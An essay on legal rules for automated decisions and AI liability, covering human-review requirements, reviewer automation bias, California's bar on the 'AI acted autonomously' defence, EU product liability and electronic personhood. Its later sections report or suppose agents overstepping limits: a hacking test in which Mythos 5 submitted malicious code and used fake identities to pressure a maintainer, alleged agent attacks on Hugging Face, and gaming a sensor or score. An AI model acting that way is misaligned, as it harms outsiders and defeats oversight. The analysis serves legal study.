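### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has replaced its Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

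Under the new Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. A clerk who merely signs off on a profile should therefore not count as meaningful human involvement. The EU's guidelines already contained something similar, but Britain has put it in the statute.

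Britain has also relaxed the rule itself. Companies can now generally make significant decisions by machine without needing one of the old exceptions, as long as they tell people about them and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The test of involvement used to determine whether a decision was lawful, but now it mostly determines who gets these safeguards.

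"Meaningful" is vague, and ministers can specify cases that do or do not count, but it is applied to the right thing, which is human involvement. A regulator can ask how long the reviewer spent on a file, what she could see and how often she changed a result, without needing a theory of machine autonomy.

### Autonomy in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that may adapt after deployment. The autonomy requirement excludes very little, because the Act's preamble describes autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement, which nearly every program has.

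The definition also requires an AI system to infer from its inputs how to produce its outputs, and this requirement excludes more systems. The preamble rules out systems that only carry out rules written by people, so a fixed formula does not qualify. Most learned credit scores presumably do, although the European Commission's 2025 guidelines put some uses of logistic regression, a standard statistical method in credit scoring, outside the definition.

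The AI Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. The oversight must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

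Autonomy helps determine how much oversight a high-risk system needs, but not whether it needs any. A highly autonomous chess program can need no oversight, and even a credit model that only makes recommendations may need a good deal. Using autonomy to help set the amount of oversight is sensible because overseers have less time to correct a system that acts without waiting for a person.

The exclusion of fixed rules is harder to defend. From 2015, the Australian government used a simple calculation, later known as Robodebt, to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The calculation spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and claimed benefits for the other six therefore appeared to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight she claimed. The government unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people in this way.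 The calculation involved no learning or inference, so a definition like the AI Act's would not have covered it. Article 22 would at least have been relevant wherever nobody properly checked the demands.

A defender of the AI Act can reply that anyone could see Robodebt's error by reading the formula, whereas finding a learned model's faults requires testing and records. That is a good argument for special testing duties but a weaker one about human oversight, because people received wrong demands for years even though the error was easy to see.

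### What the amendments changed

The duties for high-risk credit systems were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament adopted a package of changes to the AI Act in June 2026. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), the resulting regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 and left the duty of human oversight unchanged. Raposo (2026), a critic of the Act's demands on high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only provide more time.

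Article 22 of the GDPR has not changed yet. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to rewrite it, and the campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that the new wording would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) describes a compromise text for the member states that went back to a prohibition with limited exemptions.

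The more important change may be one that appears in both texts and concerns the contract exception, which requires a bank to show that an automated decision is necessary. Under the Commission's proposal, the decision could count as necessary even if an employee could have made it, and the preamble to the April 2026 compromise contains much the same clarification. An employee can assess almost any loan, so under a strict reading of "necessary" the exception would almost never apply. But if the option of using an employee does not count against the bank, it is hard to say what would. EDRi fears that automated decisions could become the default for jobs and credit, with human intervention a formality.

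The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, notes that negotiations between the two can start only after that.

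### Do reviewers correct the machine?

Human review protects people only if reviewers notice mistakes and act on them. In 2014 Polish job centres began to use a computerised questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the result, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, a 2015 report by the Panoptykon Foundation, found that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. They reportedly lacked time and worried about having to justify a change to their supervisors. The questionnaire may have been right in most cases, but it is hard to believe that it was right in more than 99% of them about something as complicated as a person's chances of finding work.

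For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre asked 1,400 professionals in banking and human resources, in Italy and Germany, to make lending or hiring decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system.

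*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from an experiment in which 528 people screened job applications with or without advice from a simulated AI. People who had no AI, or one without racial preferences, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The candidates had similar qualifications, so no single choice was clearly a mistake, and participants may have used the AI's advice to break ties. A reviewer who sees one file at a time has difficulty detecting this kind of discrimination, because it shows up only across many files.

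Reviewers do better when they know things that the machine does not. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where a fault had caused a risk-scoring tool to show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when its score was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. They had talked to the callers and could look at the families' records.

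However, a law that simply required more human decisions could make the average decision worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang compared American bail judges with an algorithm in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). When overriding the algorithm's recommendations, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

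These studies differ too much to give a general rate at which people catch errors. They do suggest it is a mistake to treat a human reviewer as a safeguard without checking what she can see and do. Reviewers may also struggle to stay alert if the machine is usually right, as drivers may when supervising a car that rarely fails.

### One application at three banks

Suppose a woman applies for a loan of €8,000. She earns €2,600 a month and started a new job five months ago. Her credit record wrongly includes an unpaid phone bill that belongs to the previous tenant of her flat.

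The first bank uses a fixed formula that gives 40 points for an income above €2,000, 30 for two years in the same job and 30 for having no unpaid bills. The bank refuses anyone with fewer than 60 points. She scores 40, so its computer sends her a refusal. Without the error, she would have scored 70 and received the loan.

The second bank has trained a model on its past loans. The model estimates a 9% chance that she will default, and the bank's limit is 6%. A clerk sees the figure and confirms the refusal, as he has done in every such case this year. If her record had been correct, the model would have estimated 5%.

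The third bank uses the same model and the same limit, but a loan officer reads the file and asks about the phone bill. The woman sends her tenancy agreement, the officer removes the bill and runs the model again, and the bank lends her the money.

Article 22 covers the first refusal and very probably the second, because the second bank's clerk contributes nothing to the decision. It would probably not cover a refusal by the third bank if the officer had found the bill genuine and decided against the loan. The AI Act, by contrast, does not cover the first bank's formula but classes the system that both other banks use as high-risk.

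For this applicant, the GDPR's grouping is better. The first two banks made the same mistake because nobody looked at the phone bill. It would be strange if the simplicity of the first bank's formula gave her a weaker right to have its decision reviewed. The kind of machine matters more to an inspector checking whether a bank treats applicants from some districts unfairly.

The stakes also matter. A refused loan can leave someone unable to repair the car she drives to work, so she needs a right to contest the result. Nobody would need that right if the first bank had used its formula to decide which customers to send a calendar.

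One could argue that Article 22 should also cover decisions in which people take part. A tired or prejudiced loan officer can also refuse a good application, and the applicant may be told no more about why. If every seriously affected applicant could ask for an explanation and a review, banks would have no reason to argue about whether a clerk's involvement was meaningful. Widening the article in this way seems right in principle, although machines pose a special problem because one bad formula can repeat the same mistake thousands of times before anyone notices.

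The main difficulty with reviewing every refusal is cost. If a bank refuses 100,000 applications a year and a proper review takes 20 minutes, reviewing them all would take about 33,000 hours, or around 20 full-time employees. If only 5% of refused applicants ask for a review, one employee could do it. Review on request is affordable, but it helps only people who suspect a mistake. The woman with the phone bill would have no reason to ask unless the bank told her that an unpaid bill had counted against her.

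## New liability statutes in California and the European Union

A right to human review can help someone whose loan application a machine has wrongly refused, but someone injured by a machine is more likely to want compensation. California has barred companies sued over such injuries from arguing that the machine acted by itself. The European Union has made it easier to sue over faulty software, and has dropped the idea, which its Parliament raised in 2017, that sophisticated robots might themselves be liable.

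### The defence California abolished

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* took effect on 1 January 2026. In lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by artificial intelligence, it bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still use any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and argue that someone else was at fault.

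The section does not define "autonomously". Its definition of AI, like the one in the EU's AI Act, probably excludes programs that only apply fixed rules, so the maker of such a program could in theory still argue that the program acted autonomously. That argument would fail, as it would have if the Brineys had made it about their shotgun.

Hardly anyone had used the defence against AI claims before California abolished it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), called it a theoretical defence that had apparently never come up in California and would probably not succeed. Its main example was Air Canada's attempt to deny responsibility for its chatbot. The committee wanted to "codify the 'obvious'", that AI systems are tools and that the only question in a lawsuit is which people or companies should be held responsible for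 them.

Supporters wanted to legislate against the argument even though it would probably fail, because a company with expensive lawyers can keep arguing for years, and an injured person may settle for less in the meantime. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter from one of the bill's sponsors to the governor, added that an AI system has no bank account or liability insurance. If companies could shift the blame to it, victims would get nothing and developers would have less reason to be careful. The letter compared such a company to the negligent owner of a dangerous dog who tries to blame the dog.

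TechNet, which represents technology executives, objected that AB 316 risked imposing strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. The committee replied that the bill did not change the basis of liability. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce then raised a narrower concern, quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), that judges would exclude any evidence about what an AI system had done, even when it was relevant to causation or to someone else's fault.

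This concern was reasonable because a developer may be unable to show that a customer misused a model without explaining how the model responded. The Senate therefore added the sentences that preserve other defences, and the Children's Advocacy Institute told the governor that the amendments had removed the opposition to the bill.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have applied the section. It might come up in a group of consolidated California lawsuits over AI output. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports that five of the cases involve wrongful death claims. But the deaths occurred before the section took effect, so the judge might first have to decide whether it applies.

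### Does autonomy return as foreseeability?

The amendment leaves an obvious way around the ban. A company that cannot argue that the AI acted by itself can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. The two defenses are closely related, because American courts usually treat a later event as breaking the causal chain only if it was unforeseeable.

The legislature's papers are not entirely consistent on this point. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), which analysed the final bill, predicted that defendants would argue that an AI system had "acted unforeseeably, a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". But it also says that the amended bill lets defendants present evidence about foreseeability. A judge would presumably follow the text of the statute, which clearly allows that evidence.

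Suppose a landlord in Sacramento uses an AI agent to run the boilers in a large block of flats as cheaply as possible. In its third month, the agent starts storing the hot water at 40°C instead of 60°C, which saves $900 a month. Legionella bacteria grow well in lukewarm water, and a tenant spends three weeks in hospital with Legionnaires' disease. She sues the agent's developer for negligence.

The developer may not argue in its defense that the agent caused the illness by choosing the temperature. It may argue that no careful developer would have expected an agent to create this danger, but that argument is weak. Heating engineers know why the water has to be kept hot, and anyone who rewards a program for saving gas should expect it to try a lower temperature. The developer may also argue that the landlord removed a safety limit. If that is true, a jury can assign some of the fault to the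 landlord.

The developer would have a better argument if it had set a firm minimum of 60°C and tested it, but the agent had learned to recalibrate a sensor so that a tank at 40°C registered as 60°C. This might have surprised any careful engineer twenty years ago, but it is much less surprising now. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a program that Dario Amodei, later Anthropic's chief executive, trained to play a boat-racing game. The program learned to drive in circles and hit other boats because this scored more points than winning the race. A developer who knows of such cases has reason to wonder whether an agent will tamper with its own measurements, and could simply deny it access to the sensor settings.

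Some harms would still be unforeseeable. If a new strain of bacteria survived at 60°C, neither the developer nor the maker of a clockwork thermostat could reasonably have protected the tenant from it, and both would have the same defence. Likewise, if an engineer had written a fixed rule lowering the water to 40°C on summer nights, the tenant's claim would be about as strong as her claim over the agent that learned to do it.

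Autonomy therefore matters only through the unpredictability criterion, and only when people could not have foreseen even the general kind of harm. Evidence that a system is unpredictable can also hurt the company that offers it. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked the platform for about two and a half days in July. It alleges both that the company's models "do not behave predictably" and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

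These claims are compatible, as they would be for the panicking horses in *Mirvahedy*. Someone who knows that a hacking agent often exceeds its instructions can foresee an attack on an outsider without knowing which one. The complaint's allegations are still unproven, and the state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, not negligence. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that the state filed the case in San Francisco on 16 November, so a ruling may not come for a long time.

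Jurors might find the state's reasoning persuasive. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. Jurors would go too far if they drew that conclusion from every accident. An accident shows that a safeguard failed, but a careful company may have had no reason to add a better one.

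Section 1714.46 is little help to the tenant if she cannot find out why the water was lukewarm. She still has to prove that the developer was careless and that its carelessness made her ill, but the developer has most of the evidence.

### Software as a defective product

The European Union has dealt more directly with the problem of proof. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It covers products that first reach the market or enter service after 8 December, so the old rules will still govern earlier ones.

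Under the directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive counts software as a product, and its preamble gives AI systems as an example of software. American courts have disagreed on whether software is a product.

A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than the law requires. The court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design, labelling and instructions, its foreseeable uses, its cybersecurity and the effect of "any ability to continue to learn" after sale. The articles on liability do not create a category of autonomous products.

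Suppose a court decides that lift doors that close after three seconds are less safe than visitors are entitled to expect. If the manufacturer of the fixed lift set the timer to three seconds before installing it, the lift was defective from the start, and the visitor who broke her wrist can recover damages from the manufacturer.

Normally a manufacturer escapes liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The European Union has removed this defence for defects caused by software, including updates, that the manufacturer still controls. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates. The learning lift kept its doors open for five seconds when it was installed in January, but for only three by June. If the manufacturer can adjust the lift over the internet, it cannot escape liability by showing that the lift was safe in January. It can also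 be liable for failing to supply an update needed to keep the lift safe.

A manufacturer might try to avoid this by selling a sealed lift that keeps learning but nobody can update. It could then argue that the defect appeared after the lift had left its control. The visitor could reply that a lift able to learn unsafe door times was defective when it was sold. The preamble supports her, since under it manufacturers should design learning products so that they do not become dangerous, and should remain liable if unexpected behaviour causes harm. It would be a bad result if a manufacturer could escape liability by making its product impossible to repair.

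The manufacturer has one defence that resembles pleading unpredictability. It escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either when the product went on sale or while the manufacturer still had control of it. The test is objective, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance. The defect itself must have been undiscoverable, so a lift manufacturer cannot use this defence merely by showing that it could not predict which visitor the doors would hit.

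### Proving what a learned system did

The visitor may not know whether the doors closed early because of a learned setting, a dirty sensor or her own mistake. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the lift's records of door times. The court can also require the manufacturer to present it in a form she can understand, where proportionate. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the lift was defective.

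The court must make the same presumption if she shows that the lift broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or that an obvious malfunction hurt her during ordinary use. The second ground resembles the American malfunction doctrine. If she proves a defect and her injury is typical of it, the court must also presume that the defect caused the injury.

Another presumption is more useful when the records are millions of learned weights. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided that the claimant shows this is likely. She might do so by showing that the doors closed unusually fast on several crowded mornings and that engineers had found nothing wrong with the sensor, without having to explain how the network arrived at three seconds. The manufacturer may try to rebut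 any of these presumptions.

A learning machine will often qualify for this help because it is hard to explain, but a simple one with clear records might not. A badly documented program that forty engineers wrote by hand over twenty years could also qualify. This seems right, because the help is for people who cannot prove their case, and whether the machine learns is only a rough guide to who they are.

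The directive's limits matter more to some victims than the ease of proof. Only natural persons can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Someone who is unfairly rejected by a hiring program but suffers none of these kinds of damage has to rely on another law.

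### Electronic persons

In a non-binding resolution of February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of dealing with harm by robots. One far more radical option was to give "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots" the status of electronic persons, responsible for making good any damage they caused. Like Matthias, the Parliament worried that ordinary liability rules would be inadequate for machines that learn and become somewhat unpredictable.

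Legal personality does not require a mind. A company can own a building and owe damages although it cannot think, so a robot could in principle do the same if somebody gave it money or an insurance policy. People who thought no existing robot deserved blame could still have supported the proposal as a way to arrange payment of damages.

If a robot alone were liable, victims could recover only what its fund contained. Suppose a delivery robot injures a cyclist, whose losses come to €300,000, and the robot's fund contains €50,000. The cyclist would lose €250,000. Requiring the owner to pay the rest would compensate her fully, but so would making the owner liable in the first place. Making the robot alone liable would also reward owners for giving up control, as would the rule on independent contractors if courts applied it to robots.

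The law could require the fund to be large enough to cover the loss, or require insurance for the whole loss. The insurance would then compensate victims whether or not the machine was a legal person. Car owners already have to buy insurance, although cars are not legal persons.

In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter to the Commission. They thought the proposal overestimated what robots could do and rested on a superficial understanding of unpredictability and learning. They also argued that no familiar model of legal status would fit robots, because a status modelled on human beings would give them human rights, and the models for companies and trusts rely on people to act on their behalf.

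The letter's point about human rights is the weakest, since a company can owe damages without having a right to dignity. The more serious objection is that giving a robot legal personality might protect the people who made or used it from liability. In an article that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted when it considered California's bill, Michael Duffy warned against any development that let those who had profited from AI avoid liability for the harm it did.

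The Parliament had abandoned the idea by October 2020, when it decided that AI systems did not need legal personality. Instead it proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. Operators could not have escaped liability by arguing that their system had caused the harm autonomously. California later adopted much the same rule.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

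The Commission chose a milder plan and in 2022 proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, alongside the new product liability rules. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. It would also have let courts presume, in some circumstances, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system to produce a harmful output or fail to produce a needed one.

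For example, an employer might have ignored a hiring program's instructions and fed it irrelevant data. A rejected applicant would have had to prove this fault and show that the program's low score had cost her the job. She might have been unable to prove that the irrelevant data had lowered her score, but if that was reasonably likely, the court could have presumed it, and the employer could have tried to rebut the presumption.

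In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it formally did so later that year. The withdrawal leaves a gap for people like this applicant, whose losses the Product Liability Directive does not cover. National law may help her, but it varies between countries. The proposed rule would have applied to AI systems in general, not specifically to autonomous ones, and was again meant to help people prove what had happened inside a system they could not inspect.

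### Should autonomous machines have their own regime?

The best argument for a special regime is that it gives developers a stronger incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose a developer could spend €1 million on extra testing that would prevent accidents costing victims an average of €3 million. Under negligence, it has to pay for those accidents only if the victims can show that a careful company would have done the testing, and they may not know that such a test exists. Under strict liability, testing would save the developer an average of €2 million, even if nobody outside the company knew about the test.

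This argument is strongest for systems whose developers know far more about the risks than anyone else. It has also gained political support since the recent cyberattacks. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that US senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, partly to give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

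A special regime can also discourage machines that are safer than people. Suppose a delivery firm's human couriers injure ten pedestrians a year, and four of the victims can prove carelessness. Robots doing the same work would injure five. If the firm is strictly liable for robots but not for couriers, it will pay for five injuries with robots and four with couriers. Other costs being equal, it will choose the couriers, and five more people a year will be hurt. Strict liability for both would avoid this, as would negligence for both if robots were held to the standard of a careful courier.

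Defenders of a special regime can reply that victims should not have to wait for legislators to reform all of accident law. Germany imposed strict liability for cars long before self-driving cars existed, without first extending it to bicycles. But Germany chose cars because they are dangerous. A regime for "autonomous" machines would cover a robot vacuum cleaner and exclude an industrial press that runs a fixed program, even though the press is more dangerous.

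Compulsory insurance raises a different difficulty. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 delivery robots, and each has a 0.1% chance a year of causing a €50,000 claim. The insurer should expect about 100 claims a year, costing €5 million, so an annual premium of €50 per robot would cover the average cost before expenses. If the accidents are independent, it will rarely face more than 130 claims in a year.

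If there is also a 1% chance each year that a faulty software update makes a tenth of the robots cause such an accident, the insurer could face 10,000 claims and have to pay €500 million at once. This risk adds another €5 million a year on average, so the premium only has to double to cover the expected cost. But the insurer would also need access to €500 million in the year of a faulty update, and many insurers would refuse the business or cap what they paid.

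Legislators could respond with a shared fund or a limit on how many machines receive an update on the same day. Either measure would make as much sense for robots running a fixed program, because the danger comes from many machines making the same mistake. A special regime may well be justified for dangerous systems that are hard to investigate and share software, but legislators can infer little about any of those features from whether a system is autonomous.

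### The UK test of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, noticed data leaving one of its systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had given AI agents a hacking challenge inside a simulated network, with access to the real internet and with some of the developers' safety filters switched off. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs an agent took action against real people or organisations.

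The most serious run involved Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, whose code anyone may inspect and propose changes to. It then created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI (2026) repeated in a follow-up that the incident had caused no real-world harm.

Suppose instead that the maintainer had accepted the code and the next update had spread it. An accounting firm in California spends $200,000 repairing its systems, and a hobby programmer loses ten years of family photographs. Suppose also that a California court can hear their claims, and that AISI cannot rely on the immunity foreign governments usually have.

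AISI "used" the AI, so section 1714.46 would bar it from arguing in its defence that the agent had acted autonomously. It could argue that nobody had foreseen anything like this. In its report, AISI describes the behaviour as new and of "an extent and severity we did not anticipate", and says that testers commonly allowed internet access and removed the filters. A court would take common practice into account but could still find that practice careless.

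The claimants would have a good reply, because AISI had asked agents to hack something, removed the filters meant to stop dangerous hacking and connected the agents to the internet. It could foresee that an agent might attack the wrong target without foreseeing fake identities. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge appear unsolvable within the intended task. AISI accepts that it was too slow to revisit its judgment about internet access as models improved, and that nobody had built real-time monitoring for the test. A court could well find AISI negligent on these facts, though its quick response and later candour count in its favour on the question of blame.

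The case against the developer is harder. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the safeguards it uses in general release models were disabled, and that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic could argue that an expert tester had taken charge of containing the model, which Section 1714.46 allows because the argument concerns another party's fault. But AISI's decision to remove the filters is unlikely to qualify as an intervening act, because AISI could remove them only as a trusted partner of the developers.

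Much would depend on what Anthropic knew or should have known about its models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The company disclosed three of them on 30 July, two days after AISI stopped its test. In August it found the fourth, which had happened in January. The claimants would ask when Anthropic found the first three, and whether a careful developer would have searched its records sooner. Anthropic could answer that those tests were different because a mistake had connected the models to the internet after they had been told they had no access.

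A company that repeated AISI's test next year would have a much weaker excuse, because it would know more about what its agent might do, even if the agent were no more autonomous than Mythos 5 was in July. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the test. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

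The maintainer might share some of the fault if he approved suspicious code without reading it. If the fake identities had deceived him, his approval would not have been an informed choice, so it would be unlikely to break the chain of causation from AISI's test to the harm. American courts often refuse to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, so the accounting firm would have to persuade the court that its damaged systems counted as property damage, and the agent's autonomy would have no bearing on that question.

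If the same thing happened in an EU country in 2027, the firm could not claim under the Product Liability Directive because it is not a natural person. The hobby programmer could claim for her photographs, but the court would first have to decide whether the directive covered the model. A manufacturer is not liable if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, and Anthropic might argue that it had supplied this unfiltered version only for testing. If that argument failed and the court found the model defective, Anthropic would have to pay her in full despite the tester's mistakes, though it could try to recover some of the money from the tester under national law.

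She probably could not use the directive against the tester, because the tester had only used the model, or against the maintainer, because the directive does not cover free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. She would have to sue the tester for negligence under national law. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would probably have helped her little, because a tester as open as AISI would already have published most of the evidence she needed.
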